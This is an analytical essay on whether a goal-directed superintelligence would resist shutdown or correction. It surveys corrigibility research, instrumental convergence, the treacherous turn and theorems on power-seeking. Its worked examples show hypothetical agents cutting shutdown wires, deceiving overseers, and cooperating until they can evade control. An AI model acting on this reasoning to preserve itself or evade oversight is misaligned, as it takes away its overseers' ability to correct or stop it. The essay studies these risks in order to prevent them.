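# Could a goal-directed superintelligence be kept from disabling its overseers? How the answer depends on what "goal-directed" means

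## The question and the terms it depends on

The people who run an AI system can normally switch it off, repair it or give it a different objective. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, have asked whether this would stay true of a system that pursues a goal and is a superintelligence, meaning roughly that it far surpasses people at intellectual work. The worry is that such a system would achieve less of its goal if people stopped or changed it, and so would have a reason to prevent them from doing so. How sound the worry is depends a good deal on what "goal-directed" means, and people have used the term loosely.

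Here, an agent is any system that chooses actions. Its overseers are the people who can shut it down, alter it or correct it, and the means they use to do so. Interference is any act by the overseers that shuts the agent down or changes its objective. Resistance is any action by the agent that makes interference less likely to happen or succeed.

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It reads archives, runs experiments and enters each new fact in a database. Its overseers have a shutdown button, and the agent knows that pressing it would end the discoveries. The agent can reach the button's wire, and it can email the person who decides whether to press the button. Its objective concerns only the discovery of facts, so it has no instructions about the button. Will it leave the wire alone, and will its emails to that person be honest?

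The button is a simplification. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, which set the terms for much of the later work, describe shutdown as a brute form of correction and study it because it makes a small, formal model. They did not expect anyone to put literal buttons on real agents. Treating the overseers as a group that agrees about when to press the button is also a simplification. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, explicitly makes this assumption and acknowledges that it is false.

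### Unable or unwilling

Keeping the fact-discovering agent from disabling its overseers could mean two things. The overseers could make it unable to disable them, by locking the button in a room it can't reach, cutting off its email and watching the wire. Or they could leave it able to disable them but build it so that it has no reason to.

Most software is safe in the first way by default. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did, so whether it shuts down depends (simplifying slightly) only on what people want. Thornley contrasts it with an imagined agent called Robot, which knows that people could shut it down, wants to achieve some goal, and has enough power to interfere, perhaps by disabling its off-switch. Whether Robot shuts down therefore also depends on what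 Robot wants.

The fact-discovering agent is in Robot's position because it has both knowledge and power. If it had the power but not the knowledge, it might still break the button, but only by accident. It would be as easy to switch off as MuZero for as long as it had the knowledge but lacked the power.

Readers who object to saying that machines "know" or "want" things can follow Thornley and read these words as shorthand for "act like they know" and "act like they want." MuZero, for example, acts like it knows that rooks are worth more than knights and acts like it wants checkmate. An agent that acts like it knows about its off-switch and acts like it wants to keep discovering facts raises the same practical problem whether or not it really knows or wants anything.

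Soares and colleagues aim for an agent that has no reason to resist its creators. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a smarter-than-human agent might find a way around its limits that the designers had not thought of.

A penalty written into the objective is a subtler safeguard with the same problem. Suppose the designers of the fact-discovering agent subtract points whenever it deceives its overseers. If the agent still scores higher when the overseers believe something false, the penalty gives it a reason to look for ways of shaping their beliefs that fall outside the designers' definition of deception. Soares and colleagues object to this design even if the agent finds none, because the designers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them and are relying on the search to fail. They compare the penalty to adding a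 refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil, which would not be a sensible repair.

This seems right as an account of what to aim for. It is a weaker argument against external restraints as a second line of defence, since an overseer who isn't sure about an agent's motives has good reason to keep them in place. It does show why good behaviour is hard to interpret. An agent that can't disable its shutdown button and an agent that has no reason to will both leave it alone, so an overseer who checks only whether the button still works couldn't tell them apart until the first agent learned to get past its restraints.

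Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They list four requirements as a minimum, here applied to the fact-discovering agent:

1. It must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. When the overseers reach for the button, the agent doesn't block them.
2. It must not manipulate or deceive them. No email assures them that all is well when it isn't.
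3. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. If a mouse gnaws through the wire, the overseers hear about it.
4. It must preserve their ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems. If it writes a second program to search a distant archive, that program has to be corrigible too.

These requirements go further than having no reason to resist. An agent that didn't care whether its button worked would never cut the wire, but it wouldn't mention the mouse either. Resistance also includes some harmless conduct. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that lowers the chance of shutdown because the extra trouble it takes to make a new subagent corrigible happens to convince its programmers that they needn't press the button.

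Thornley addresses a narrower problem, the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Competence matters because a useless agent is easy to make safe, and developers who must choose between safety and usefulness may choose usefulness. Thornley argues that a button that works even on an agent with the wrong goals is worth having, because nobody has yet managed to reliably build agents that always do what people want, which would include stopping whenever people wanted them to.

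### The vocabulary of decision theory

Most of the argument uses a small set of terms from decision theory, the study of how agents choose or should choose.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. The example agent's final goal is to discover facts. Computing time is an instrumental goal, because the agent would have no use for it if it could discover just as many facts without it. Staying in operation would probably be an instrumental goal too, so the agent might try to do it even if its designers gave it nothing like a survival instinct. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation.

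An outcome is a state of the world that results from action, such as a database of a thousand facts at the end of the year. A history (Thornley calls it a "trajectory") is the whole sequence of states and actions that led there. Two histories can end in the same outcome. For example, an agent could collect its thousand facts without ever touching the button, or it could cut the wire in January and collect the same thousand.

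A utility function gives each outcome, or each history, a number for how much the agent prefers it. If that number depends only on how many facts are in the database in December, the two histories above get the same number. A function defined over whole histories could give a lower number to the one with the cut wire.

Agents rarely know what will follow from an action, so they need a way to compare gambles. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by the probability of each result. Suppose an agent can either search an archive that is sure to yield 10 facts or run an experiment that has a 30% chance of yielding 40 facts and otherwise yields none. If utility is the number of facts, the archive has an expected utility of 10 and the experiment has an expected utility of 0.3 × 40 = 12, so an agent that maximises expected utility runs the experiment.

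Another agent might value each extra fact less than the one before, so that its utility is the square root of the number of facts. The archive then has an expected utility of about 3.2 and the experiment about 1.9, so this agent chooses the archive. Both agents "want to discover facts", but that phrase doesn't specify an agent's utility function, so it doesn't determine what the agent will do.

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. Thornley stresses that the probabilities represent what the agent believes, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. For example, a fact-discovering agent that wrongly thought its button was disconnected would see no benefit in cutting the wire.

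A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does, or with what probability, in every situation. A policy for the example agent could begin "search the archive until someone presses the button, then stop" or "cut the wire on the first day, then search." A complete policy also covers situations that never come up, which is one reason watching an agent for a while can't fully reveal its policy.

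A Markov decision process combines these pieces into one model. It is standard in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial, error and reward. At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the description of a state has to include everything about the world that affects what comes next.

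For the fact-discovering agent, a state might be "412 facts, button connected, agent running", and the possible actions might be to search, to wait or to cut the wire. Suppose that searching in this state has a 60% chance of raising the count to 413 facts, a 39% chance of leaving it at 412, and a 1% chance of ending with the agent switched off because the overseers pressed the button during that step. Once the agent is off, it stays off. Cutting the wire takes a step and yields no facts, but it removes the 1% chance of being switched off from every later step.

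The last ingredient is the reward, a number that the process attaches to each step, here 1 for a new fact and 0 otherwise. Reward is a signal that designers use to train a system, while a utility function describes the preferences of the trained agent. The two may differ. An agent rewarded for each new fact might have come to value facts, or something else that accompanied them during training. Thornley leaves the reward function out of the framework because the agents in it have finished their training. Thornley also notes that engineers who train today's most capable systems have little idea what goes on inside them, and that the systems often behave in ways nobody intended.

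### Where the worry comes from

The worry about control is older than this vocabulary, though the early versions differ from the modern one more than a quick retelling suggests.

On 15 May 1951 the BBC's Third Programme broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk in which the mathematician Alan Turing wondered where people would be if machines came to think more intelligently than people did. He said people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". His point was about humiliation, and he did not suggest that a machine might guard its power supply. In another radio talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing expected machines to take control at some stage, as they do in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

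Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, rejected the popular assumption that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have made in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His main reason was that a machine may handle its data faster than people can follow, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does nothing to prevent a shutdown, but the owner doesn't know that one is needed.

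One passage of Wiener's does suggest that a machine might resist control. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together", and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated duller Roman masters. Slaves, however, are people with their own motives, and Wiener doesn't explain why a machine would have such motives.

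The statistician I. J. Good wrote about the same prospect three times in these years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) expected that machines that design better machines would bring about either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". His best-known statement, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good didn't say what would determine whether a machine was docile.

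Good considered self-preservation in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead. The 1965 paper has the same idea, taken from a science fiction story about a machine that didn't want to lose its job. Both works treat selfishness as a trait that a machine may or may not have. The 1965 paper also mentions, in a passage on perception, the principle that a rational agent maximises expected utility, but Good didn't connect this principle to self-preservation.

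Later writers put them together. Soares and colleagues and Thornley both trace the modern argument to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, writing in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2012. In their version, the machine needn't be selfish. Almost any final goal, including the discovery of facts, gives it a reason to keep running and to keep that goal, because it can usually do more for the goal that way. This claim is far stronger than any of the early ones, because a designer could hope to leave selfishness out of a machine but could hardly get useful work from a machine without goals.

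It also makes the meaning of "goal" matter much more. "Goal-directed" has at least three meanings in this literature, and writers have often stated the argument without choosing one. Good had already encountered this difficulty in 1962, when he answered the objection that machines can't have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. He replied that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated". They do, but nobody expects a homing missile to act against the officer who can abort its flight.

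More recent authors are more careful about which agents they mean, but they don't all mean the same ones. Soares and colleagues specify in a footnote that they mean agents that attempt to maximise expected utility. Thornley's theorems apply more widely, to agents that one can model as if they had beliefs and preferences of certain kinds. People built the fact-discovering agent to discover facts, but that doesn't settle in what sense, if any, the agent itself has the goal of discovering them.

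## Why a fixed objective gives a reason to resist interference

Suppose the fact-discovering agent does have the goal people built it for, in the demanding sense that it compares its available actions and takes the one it expects to yield the most facts. Suppose also that its objective is fixed, so nothing it learns changes what it counts as success. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) calls this the "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it.

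In an article for Scientific American, Russell illustrates how such an agent could come to resist shutdown with a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Russell calls this incentive to survive a logical consequence of having a purpose.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on if turning it off would stop it from playing. This is right, but it leaves out most of the conditions the conclusion needs, and people disagree about those conditions.

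### The argument in five premises

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell word the argument differently, but it comes to something like this:

1. The agent cares about outcomes that lie in the future, after the moment when its overseers might interfere.
2. Interference would make the outcomes it favours less likely.
3. The agent knows this.
4. It can do something that makes interference less likely to happen or succeed.
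5. Nothing else it cares about outweighs what it would gain by doing so.

If all five hold, the agent resists.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, starts from an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". If the agent still exists later, it can often act then to make the goal more likely to be achieved, so it has an instrumental reason to survive. Bostrom claims only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise such instrumental reasons.

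A fixed objective gives a system reason to resist interference only if nothing else outweighs the gain from resisting. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This qualification leaves open the possibility that designers could put something into the objective that outweighs the gain. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. We wouldn't say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, for example, even though they do it to stay out of trouble.

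*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards won games and gives no negative weight to murder. If the robot believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently.

An agent that valued survival for its own sake would have a different fault. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how this could happen even when people only want the agent to shut down. If the agent treats steps towards a goal as the goal itself, it may collect a little reward for each step towards shutdown, then stay on to collect more. The five premises don't explain this behaviour, since the agent's task requires it to shut down.

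### The resistance inequality

For an agent that maximises expected utility, whether to resist is a matter of arithmetic. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the choice that Thornley's agents face. The agent can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g, or it can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f. Let U be the utility the agent expects if it keeps running, P the utility it expects if someone shuts it down, and c what it costs to resist. The two options are then worth:

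Leaving the button alone: (1 − g)U + gP

Resisting: (1 − f)U + fP − c

Subtracting the value of leaving the button alone from the value of resisting gives (g − f)(U − P) − c. So the agent resists when

(g − f)(U − P) > c.

The left side is the amount by which resisting lowers the probability of shutdown, multiplied by the value the agent would lose if it were shut down. The right side is the value it gives up by resisting.

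Suppose the fact-discovering agent expects to find 100 facts if it keeps running and 20 if someone shuts it down. The chance that someone presses the button is 0.3 if the agent does nothing and 0.05 if it cuts the wire, which takes time in which it could have found 5 facts. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 facts. If it cuts the wire, it expects 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 − 5 = 91. The inequality gives the same difference, 0.25 × 80 − 5 = 15. Soares and colleagues make nearly the same comparison in one of their proofs, except that their agent bears the loss from resisting only if it keeps running. With that change, the agent in this example would expect 91.25 facts from cutting the wire.

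The inequality depends on each premise. If the agent didn't care about anything after the press, U and P would be equal and it would have nothing to gain by resisting. The gap between them depends on how interference affects the goal. Suppose the overseers would replace the agent with another system that brought the total to 95 facts. The agent counts facts no matter who finds them, so P rises to 95. Avoiding shutdown is then worth only 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 facts, and the agent wouldn't give up 5 facts for that. "Self-preservation" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the agent's aim, which is to increase the total number of facts found.

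g, f, U and P are the agent's own estimates, so they depend on what it knows. An agent that had never heard of the button would put g at zero. The difference between g and f depends on the agent's abilities. If the overseers lock the button in a room it can't reach, f stays at 0.3 and resisting gains it nothing. c has to cover everything the agent gives up by resisting, including any damage to other things it cares about. If it disliked cutting the wire as much as losing 30 facts, c would be 35 and it would leave the wire alone.

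The same arithmetic explains why Omohundro's robot would try to stop the roboticist as well as protect its plug. If the overseers will try ten times to shut the agent down, and it can hold its chance of shutdown to 0.05 each time, it still has about a 40% chance of ending up off. With 80 facts at stake, preventing all ten attempts at once would be worth roughly 32 facts more than resisting them one by one, even before counting what the agent gives up each time it resists.

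### When the overseers change the objective

Overseers can also leave the agent running and give it a different objective. Its current objective gives it a reason to resist this, even though its survival isn't threatened. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, and Bostrom calls the resulting instrumental goal "goal-content integrity". It applies only to final goals, so the agent will still change its instrumental goals whenever it learns of a better way to achieve its final ones.

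The same inequality applies, but P is now the number of facts the agent expects if the change goes through. Suppose the overseers want to turn the agent into a proofreader, which would come across 30 new facts in its work. The agent deciding today whether to resist judges the change by the number of facts, however well the proofreader might do by its own standards. It therefore sets P at 30 and, with the other numbers unchanged, gains 0.25 × 70 − 5 = 12.5 by resisting. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose makers want it to play checkers as well. The robot would resist because it would end up playing less chess.

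A change of objective can be worse for the current goal than shutdown. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. If it were switched off, it would stop helping books, but with the new goal it would destroy them. Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity, or keeping its goals unchanged, is in a sense more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself or move to another machine. If a program's goal is to discover facts, any copy with the same goal can continue the work, but a copy whose goal has been changed to proofreading would contribute little to it.

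Soares and colleagues argue that, by default, an agent would still have reason to resist correction even if it understood that its makers had made a mistake. Suppose it learns that they meant it to discover useful facts but accidentally left out the word "useful". Its utility function still counts all facts, so it would evaluate a switch to useful facts as a loss. It might even have a reason to let its makers believe that they had got the objective right. Clark (2026) similarly argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent can know exactly where its objective came from without that knowledge affecting its choices, unless its objective is to do whatever its makers intended.

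Omohundro and Bostrom both allow that an agent might sometimes change its goals or let others change them. It might delete a part of its utility function if storing that part uses more resources than it is likely to be worth. It might give itself the final goal of keeping its promises, so that others will deal with it, or of retaliating at any cost, so that others will leave it alone. It might accept a partial change to avoid something worse, as when a defeated military system agrees to modifications that preserve some of its original goals because it would otherwise be destroyed. These cases fit the argument because the agent's current goals favour the change in each of them.

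People fit this argument less well, because they often seem content to let their values drift. Bostrom mentions someone who decides to have a child and doesn't yet value the child for its own sake, but expects to. That person may already have a final goal about what kind of person to become. An artificial agent could have a similar goal, but designers would have to build it in or hope that training produced it.

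### Why the agent may cooperate while it is weak

In the example so far, resistance has lowered the chance of shutdown, but a weak agent's resistance could easily raise it. Suppose the overseers would notice a cut wire at once, reconnect it, and then press the button with probability 0.6. Cutting the wire would then yield an expected 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 − 5 = 47 facts, compared with 76 for doing nothing.

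Cooperating may be better still for the agent. Suppose its overseers want only useful facts, and sticking to those would lose the agent 10 facts but reduce the chance of a button press to 0.1. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 − 10 = 82, so the agent does what its overseers want. Later it learns to disable the button without anyone noticing, at the original figures of f = 0.05 and c = 5. Resisting is now worth 91, so the agent stops cooperating, even though its objective has not changed.

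Soares and colleagues mention an extreme version, in which an agent pursues its programmers' intended objective only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. They call this a "treacherous turn", a term from a 2014 book by Bostrom. The idea already appears in Bostrom's 2012 paper, where an agent that wants to calculate the decimals of pi cooperates for as long as cooperation yields the most decimals. If the agent comes to expect that destroying the human species would yield more, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn".

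The agent in the example can be "treacherous" without having plotted anything in advance. It only has to choose the best available action each time and understand how its overseers will react. So even a long record of good behaviour wouldn't show that it wanted only useful facts.

### Human override as a cost to any lasting goal

Clark turns the argument into a general model by treating the overseers' power as a cost that falls on any goal that takes time. Clark calls this power a veto: people can modify, suspend or end the agent's pursuit of its goal at any time and for any reason. Let X* be what the agent would expect to achieve if nobody ever used the veto, v the probability that somebody uses it, and L the expected loss if they do. The veto then costs the goal

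d = vL,

and the agent expects to achieve X* − d. With the fact-discovering agent's numbers, X* is 100, v is 0.3 and L is 80. So d is 24 and the agent expects 76 facts, the value of leaving the button alone. The calculation would be the same for chess games or cups of coffee.

A positive d gives the agent a reason to prefer a weaker veto, but it doesn't settle what the agent will do. Clark considers four responses: complying, becoming indispensable, influencing the people who hold the veto, and removing them or their power. Leaving aside some further costs, the gain from any response over complying is

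R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d),

where q is the probability that the response works, Δ is how much of d it recovers, c is its cost, p is the probability that it provokes an intervention that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and d′ is the expected loss if it does. When success is certain, this reduces to the resistance inequality. Cutting the wire brings the cost of the veto down from 24 facts to 4, so Δ is 20 and R is 20 − 5 = 15.

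If cutting the wire works only 70% of the time and otherwise leads to certain shutdown, then R is 0.7 × 20 − 5 − 0.3 × (80 − 24) = −7.8, and the agent does better to comply. Removing humanity would also end the supply of electricity, hardware and maintenance that people provide to the agent. If those are worth more to the goal than d, the agent would be worse off removing humanity than putting up with the veto, even if removal required no resources and was certain to work.

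The model has to assume that the agent's preferences are complete and consistent and that it maximises expected utility, so it doesn't cover the agents with incomplete preferences that Thornley proposes. It also has to assume that the goal requires the agent to keep running, with the same objective, for some time. This excludes goals that the agent could hand to someone else, or set irreversibly in motion and then leave. Clark compares a stronger veto with a weaker one while holding fixed everything that people supply to the agent and the severity of their interventions.

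Clark also assumes that the agent's goal is "settled", meaning that the agent doesn't expect interventions to teach it anything about its objective, or its overseers to catch its mistakes. If the fact-discovering agent thought it sometimes filed falsehoods, and that its overseers would notice, their oversight might help it more than it hindered it, and d would be negative. Clark admits that with all the conditions attached the central claim is "nearly analytic", meaning that it follows almost from the definitions. That seems right, so the remaining question is whether real agents would meet the conditions. Clark conjectures that settled goals are the default, but concedes that no result so far shows whether they are.

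### Agents with more than one goal

Bostrom's thesis combines two claims: that certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents would pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the second doesn't follow from the first. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Arguments for existential risk depend on an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

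Thorstad applies this to shutdown. Staying in operation may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respect for human preferences. Inferring that an agent will avoid shutdown therefore requires assumptions about which goals it has and how much weight each carries. In the situations that matter most for existential risk, where continued operation would lead to catastrophe, the catastrophe would also set back many goals.

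Thorstad adds that a shutdown request is evidence that carrying on is dangerous, because people who urgently want an agent to stop may well have seen something it missed. Suppose such a request convinces the fact-discovering agent that carrying on has an 80% chance of wrecking its archives and leaving it with 10 facts. Then U falls from 100 to 28, and resisting is worth only 0.25 × 8 = 2 facts before counting the downsides of resisting, so the agent leaves the wire alone.

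The best reply is that an agent can have many goals and still combine them into one overall preference. Omohundro pointed out in the 2008 talk that realistic agents have conflicting goals, and that a utility function is a way of weighing them against each other. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has a single U and a single P, however many goals it has. Every goal that goes better with the agent running widens the gap between U and P. To prevent resistance, the goals that favour shutdown, or that count against resisting it, must have enough weight to close the gap or make resisting not worthwhile.

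How strong the aversion to disobedience must be depends on the stakes. An aversion worth 30 facts was enough when resisting gained 20. If the agent expects 1,000 facts from running and 200 from shutdown, resisting gains 200 before any losses, and the same aversion no longer stops it. People who wouldn't rob a bank for any sum seem to have something closer to a rule than to an aversion that a large enough gain could outweigh. Designers could try to give an agent such a rule, but they would have to get it right, which is again the problem of making an agent want what they meant it to want.

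Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thorstad's dog, for example, doesn't always obey, but it won't eat its owner. Present language models also seem to understand what people mean. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* imagines a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can run trials on them. When Thorstad put this idea to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a capable system would know why the plan is wrong, but much weaker evidence about how much those reasons would affect its choices. An agent can know what its makers meant and still count only facts when it chooses what to do.

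Similarly, the evidence in a shutdown request can persuade the fact-discovering agent to stop only if the overseers' reasons are relevant to something it cares about. If the agent thinks they want to save electricity, the request gives it no reason to expect to discover fewer facts by carrying on. The prospect of catastrophe likewise deters only an agent that expects the catastrophe and cares about it. But overseers are most likely to need the shutdown button when they and the agent disagree about what will happen next.

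I think Thorstad is right that the argument doesn't establish that agents would resist shutdown even if doing so caused a catastrophe. But an agent can disable its overseers without causing one. Clark observes that a correctly specified goal of human welfare rules out destroying the people whose welfare it concerns, but doesn't by itself rule out weakening their control. If an agent with that goal expected to do more good running than switched off, it could mislead the few people able to switch it off and leave everyone else as well off as before. It would have a reason not to do this if its goal also included people's informed control over it.

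## How many goals make avoiding shutdown worthwhile

The resistance inequality shows whether an agent with known goals would resist. Omohundro and Bostrom made the broader claim that agents with a wide range of final goals have a reason to stay in operation, but neither said how wide the range was or how to measure it. Several researchers have since tried to make the claim exact, mostly by proving theorems about Markov decision processes in which a reward function represents the agent's goal. The theorems are sound, but their implications for the AI systems people train are much less clear.

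### One end state against three

Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of four states. If it lets its overseers press the shutdown button, it will be off. If it stops them, it can stay in an archive, a laboratory or a library. Nobody knows what the agent values, so we draw a reward for each state independently from the same distribution and assume the agent wants to end up in the state with the highest reward. Ignoring ties, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so being off is best in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, the agent gains by stopping its overseers. If it could choose from 99 places instead of three, being off would be best in one case in a hundred.

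The same fraction comes out without any random draw. A reward function that favours shutdown might give 9 to being off and 6, 4 and 1 to the other three states. These numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and only 6 of those give the 9 to being off. Each assignment is a permutation of the original reward function. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses permutations to define what "most reward functions" means. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations satisfy the claim as violate it.

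Their theorems concern optimal policies, which collect at least as much reward as any other policy could, in environments with a finite number of states. Suppose one action leaves the agent able to do everything that a second action would, once the states are relabelled, and perhaps more. Then, given some conditions on how the states connect, the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations of a reward function as the second. This is because, whenever the second action is better under one permutation, exchanging the rewards of the matching states gives a permutation under which the first is better. Different permutations stay different after the exchange, so the second action can't be better under more permutations than the first.

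Being shut down limits an agent about as much as any state can, because the agent can't leave it. Turner and colleagues show that an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited run tends not to settle in any given state when it could settle in several others. It therefore tends to avoid being shut down. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the final screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

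They also define a state's power, roughly as the average reward an optimal agent could get from that state onward, across a range of possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, and a state that offers a lasting choice between two places has a power of 2/3. Seeking power in this sense isn't always optimal. In one of their examples, a route that leads to three end states has more power than a route that leads to two of them, but it takes longer to reach the two they share, so it is optimal in only a third of cases.

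The count also ignores any reward an agent loses by resisting, because the theorem is only about which end state is best. Suppose the four rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the overseers will certainly press the button, and the agent can certainly stop them. If stopping them lowers the agent's reward by 0.2, the share of agents that resist falls from 75% to 55%. If it lowers the reward by 0.5, the share falls to 27%.

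### Agents that fall short of optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency depends on whether a way of making decisions is retargetable, not on whether it is optimal. Roughly, it is retargetable if changing the goal can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose that each goal that leads an agent to choose shutdown has n permutations that lead it to avoid shutdown, and that all the resulting goals are different. Then at least n times as many goals lead to avoiding shutdown as lead to choosing it. Ignoring ties, the share of goals that lead to avoiding shutdown is at least n/(n + 1). In the archive example, n is 3 and the share is three quarters.

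One example is a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes: an apple, a cherry and death by ghost. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these. An agent that maximises utility chooses death in the two cases where death is worth 10, and an agent that minimises utility chooses it in the two where death is worth 0. An agent that usually picks better outcomes but sometimes errs has a 99% chance of choosing death when it is worth 10 and a chance below 1% otherwise. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive when death is worth 0 and has an even chance of surviving in the other four cases. This last agent is never more likely to die than to survive, even though it isn't trying to get the best outcome.

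An agent isn't retargetable if it does the same thing whatever its goal, or if it lacks the skill to reach other outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the early learning algorithm DQN couldn't get out of the first room, so changing its reward wouldn't have sent it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are more retargetable, since a method is useful partly because it can train agents for many different tasks. They thought the agents of 2022 were harmless in this respect because those agents couldn't learn the complicated behaviour needed to resist shutdown.

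This extends the result to a much wider class of agents, but it still counts permutations. It also concerns what happens as designers vary the reward, and a trained agent may not have the reward as its goal. Clark notes that Turner has made this argument, and treats it as a caution against applying the theorems directly to trained systems.

### Goals compatible with training

Training at least rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only goals compatible with training, meaning reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in the training situations is optimal. One of their examples is the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both compatible goals. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to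 the end.

Suppose a trained agent is in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and every state it can reach from there is also new. Permuting the rewards of the new states doesn't affect how the agent behaves in training, so every such permutation of a compatible goal is also compatible.

The proof then swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can revisit. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 10, which the agent collects once, a certain room gives 2 on every visit, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a quarter. Staying in the room forever is worth 2 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 8, so the agent prefers to shut down. After the swap, shutdown is worth 2 and staying in the room is worth 40, so the agent prefers to stay.

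This works whenever the room is worth V immediate visits, with V greater than 1. Shutdown can then be best only if its reward is at least V times the room's, and so is the larger of the two. Swapping the rewards gives the larger one to the room, where the agent can collect it repeatedly. With n such rooms there are n different swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

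Krakovna and Kramar state the assumptions this requires. The agent must learn a goal, and every compatible goal must be equally likely. Rewards must never be negative, and the agent must give enough weight to the future. It must also be unable to reach any training situation from the new one. Some of these assumptions matter a lot. For example, *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) mentions an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except at shutdown, where the reward is zero. This agent would shut down as soon as it could, so it would be fairly safe but not very useful.

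### Which states to count

Suppose the agent with four end states has an indicator light that can be green, amber or red when the agent is off. If these count as three separate end states, being off is best in three cases out of six instead of one in four, even though nothing important about the agent or its overseers has changed.

Thorstad turns this sort of problem into an objection by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions. Perhaps designers can therefore make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland or, more plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see that its states are all much alike and value them similarly. If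 so, the number of states is also a poor guide to how the agent would treat shutdown.

How many goals favour avoiding shutdown also depends on whether the goals concern outcomes or actions. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. Most permutations of a goal about where the player ends up favour climbing down, but four fifths of the permutations of a goal about only the first move favour one that kills it. They consider goals about actions less worrying, but also less useful.

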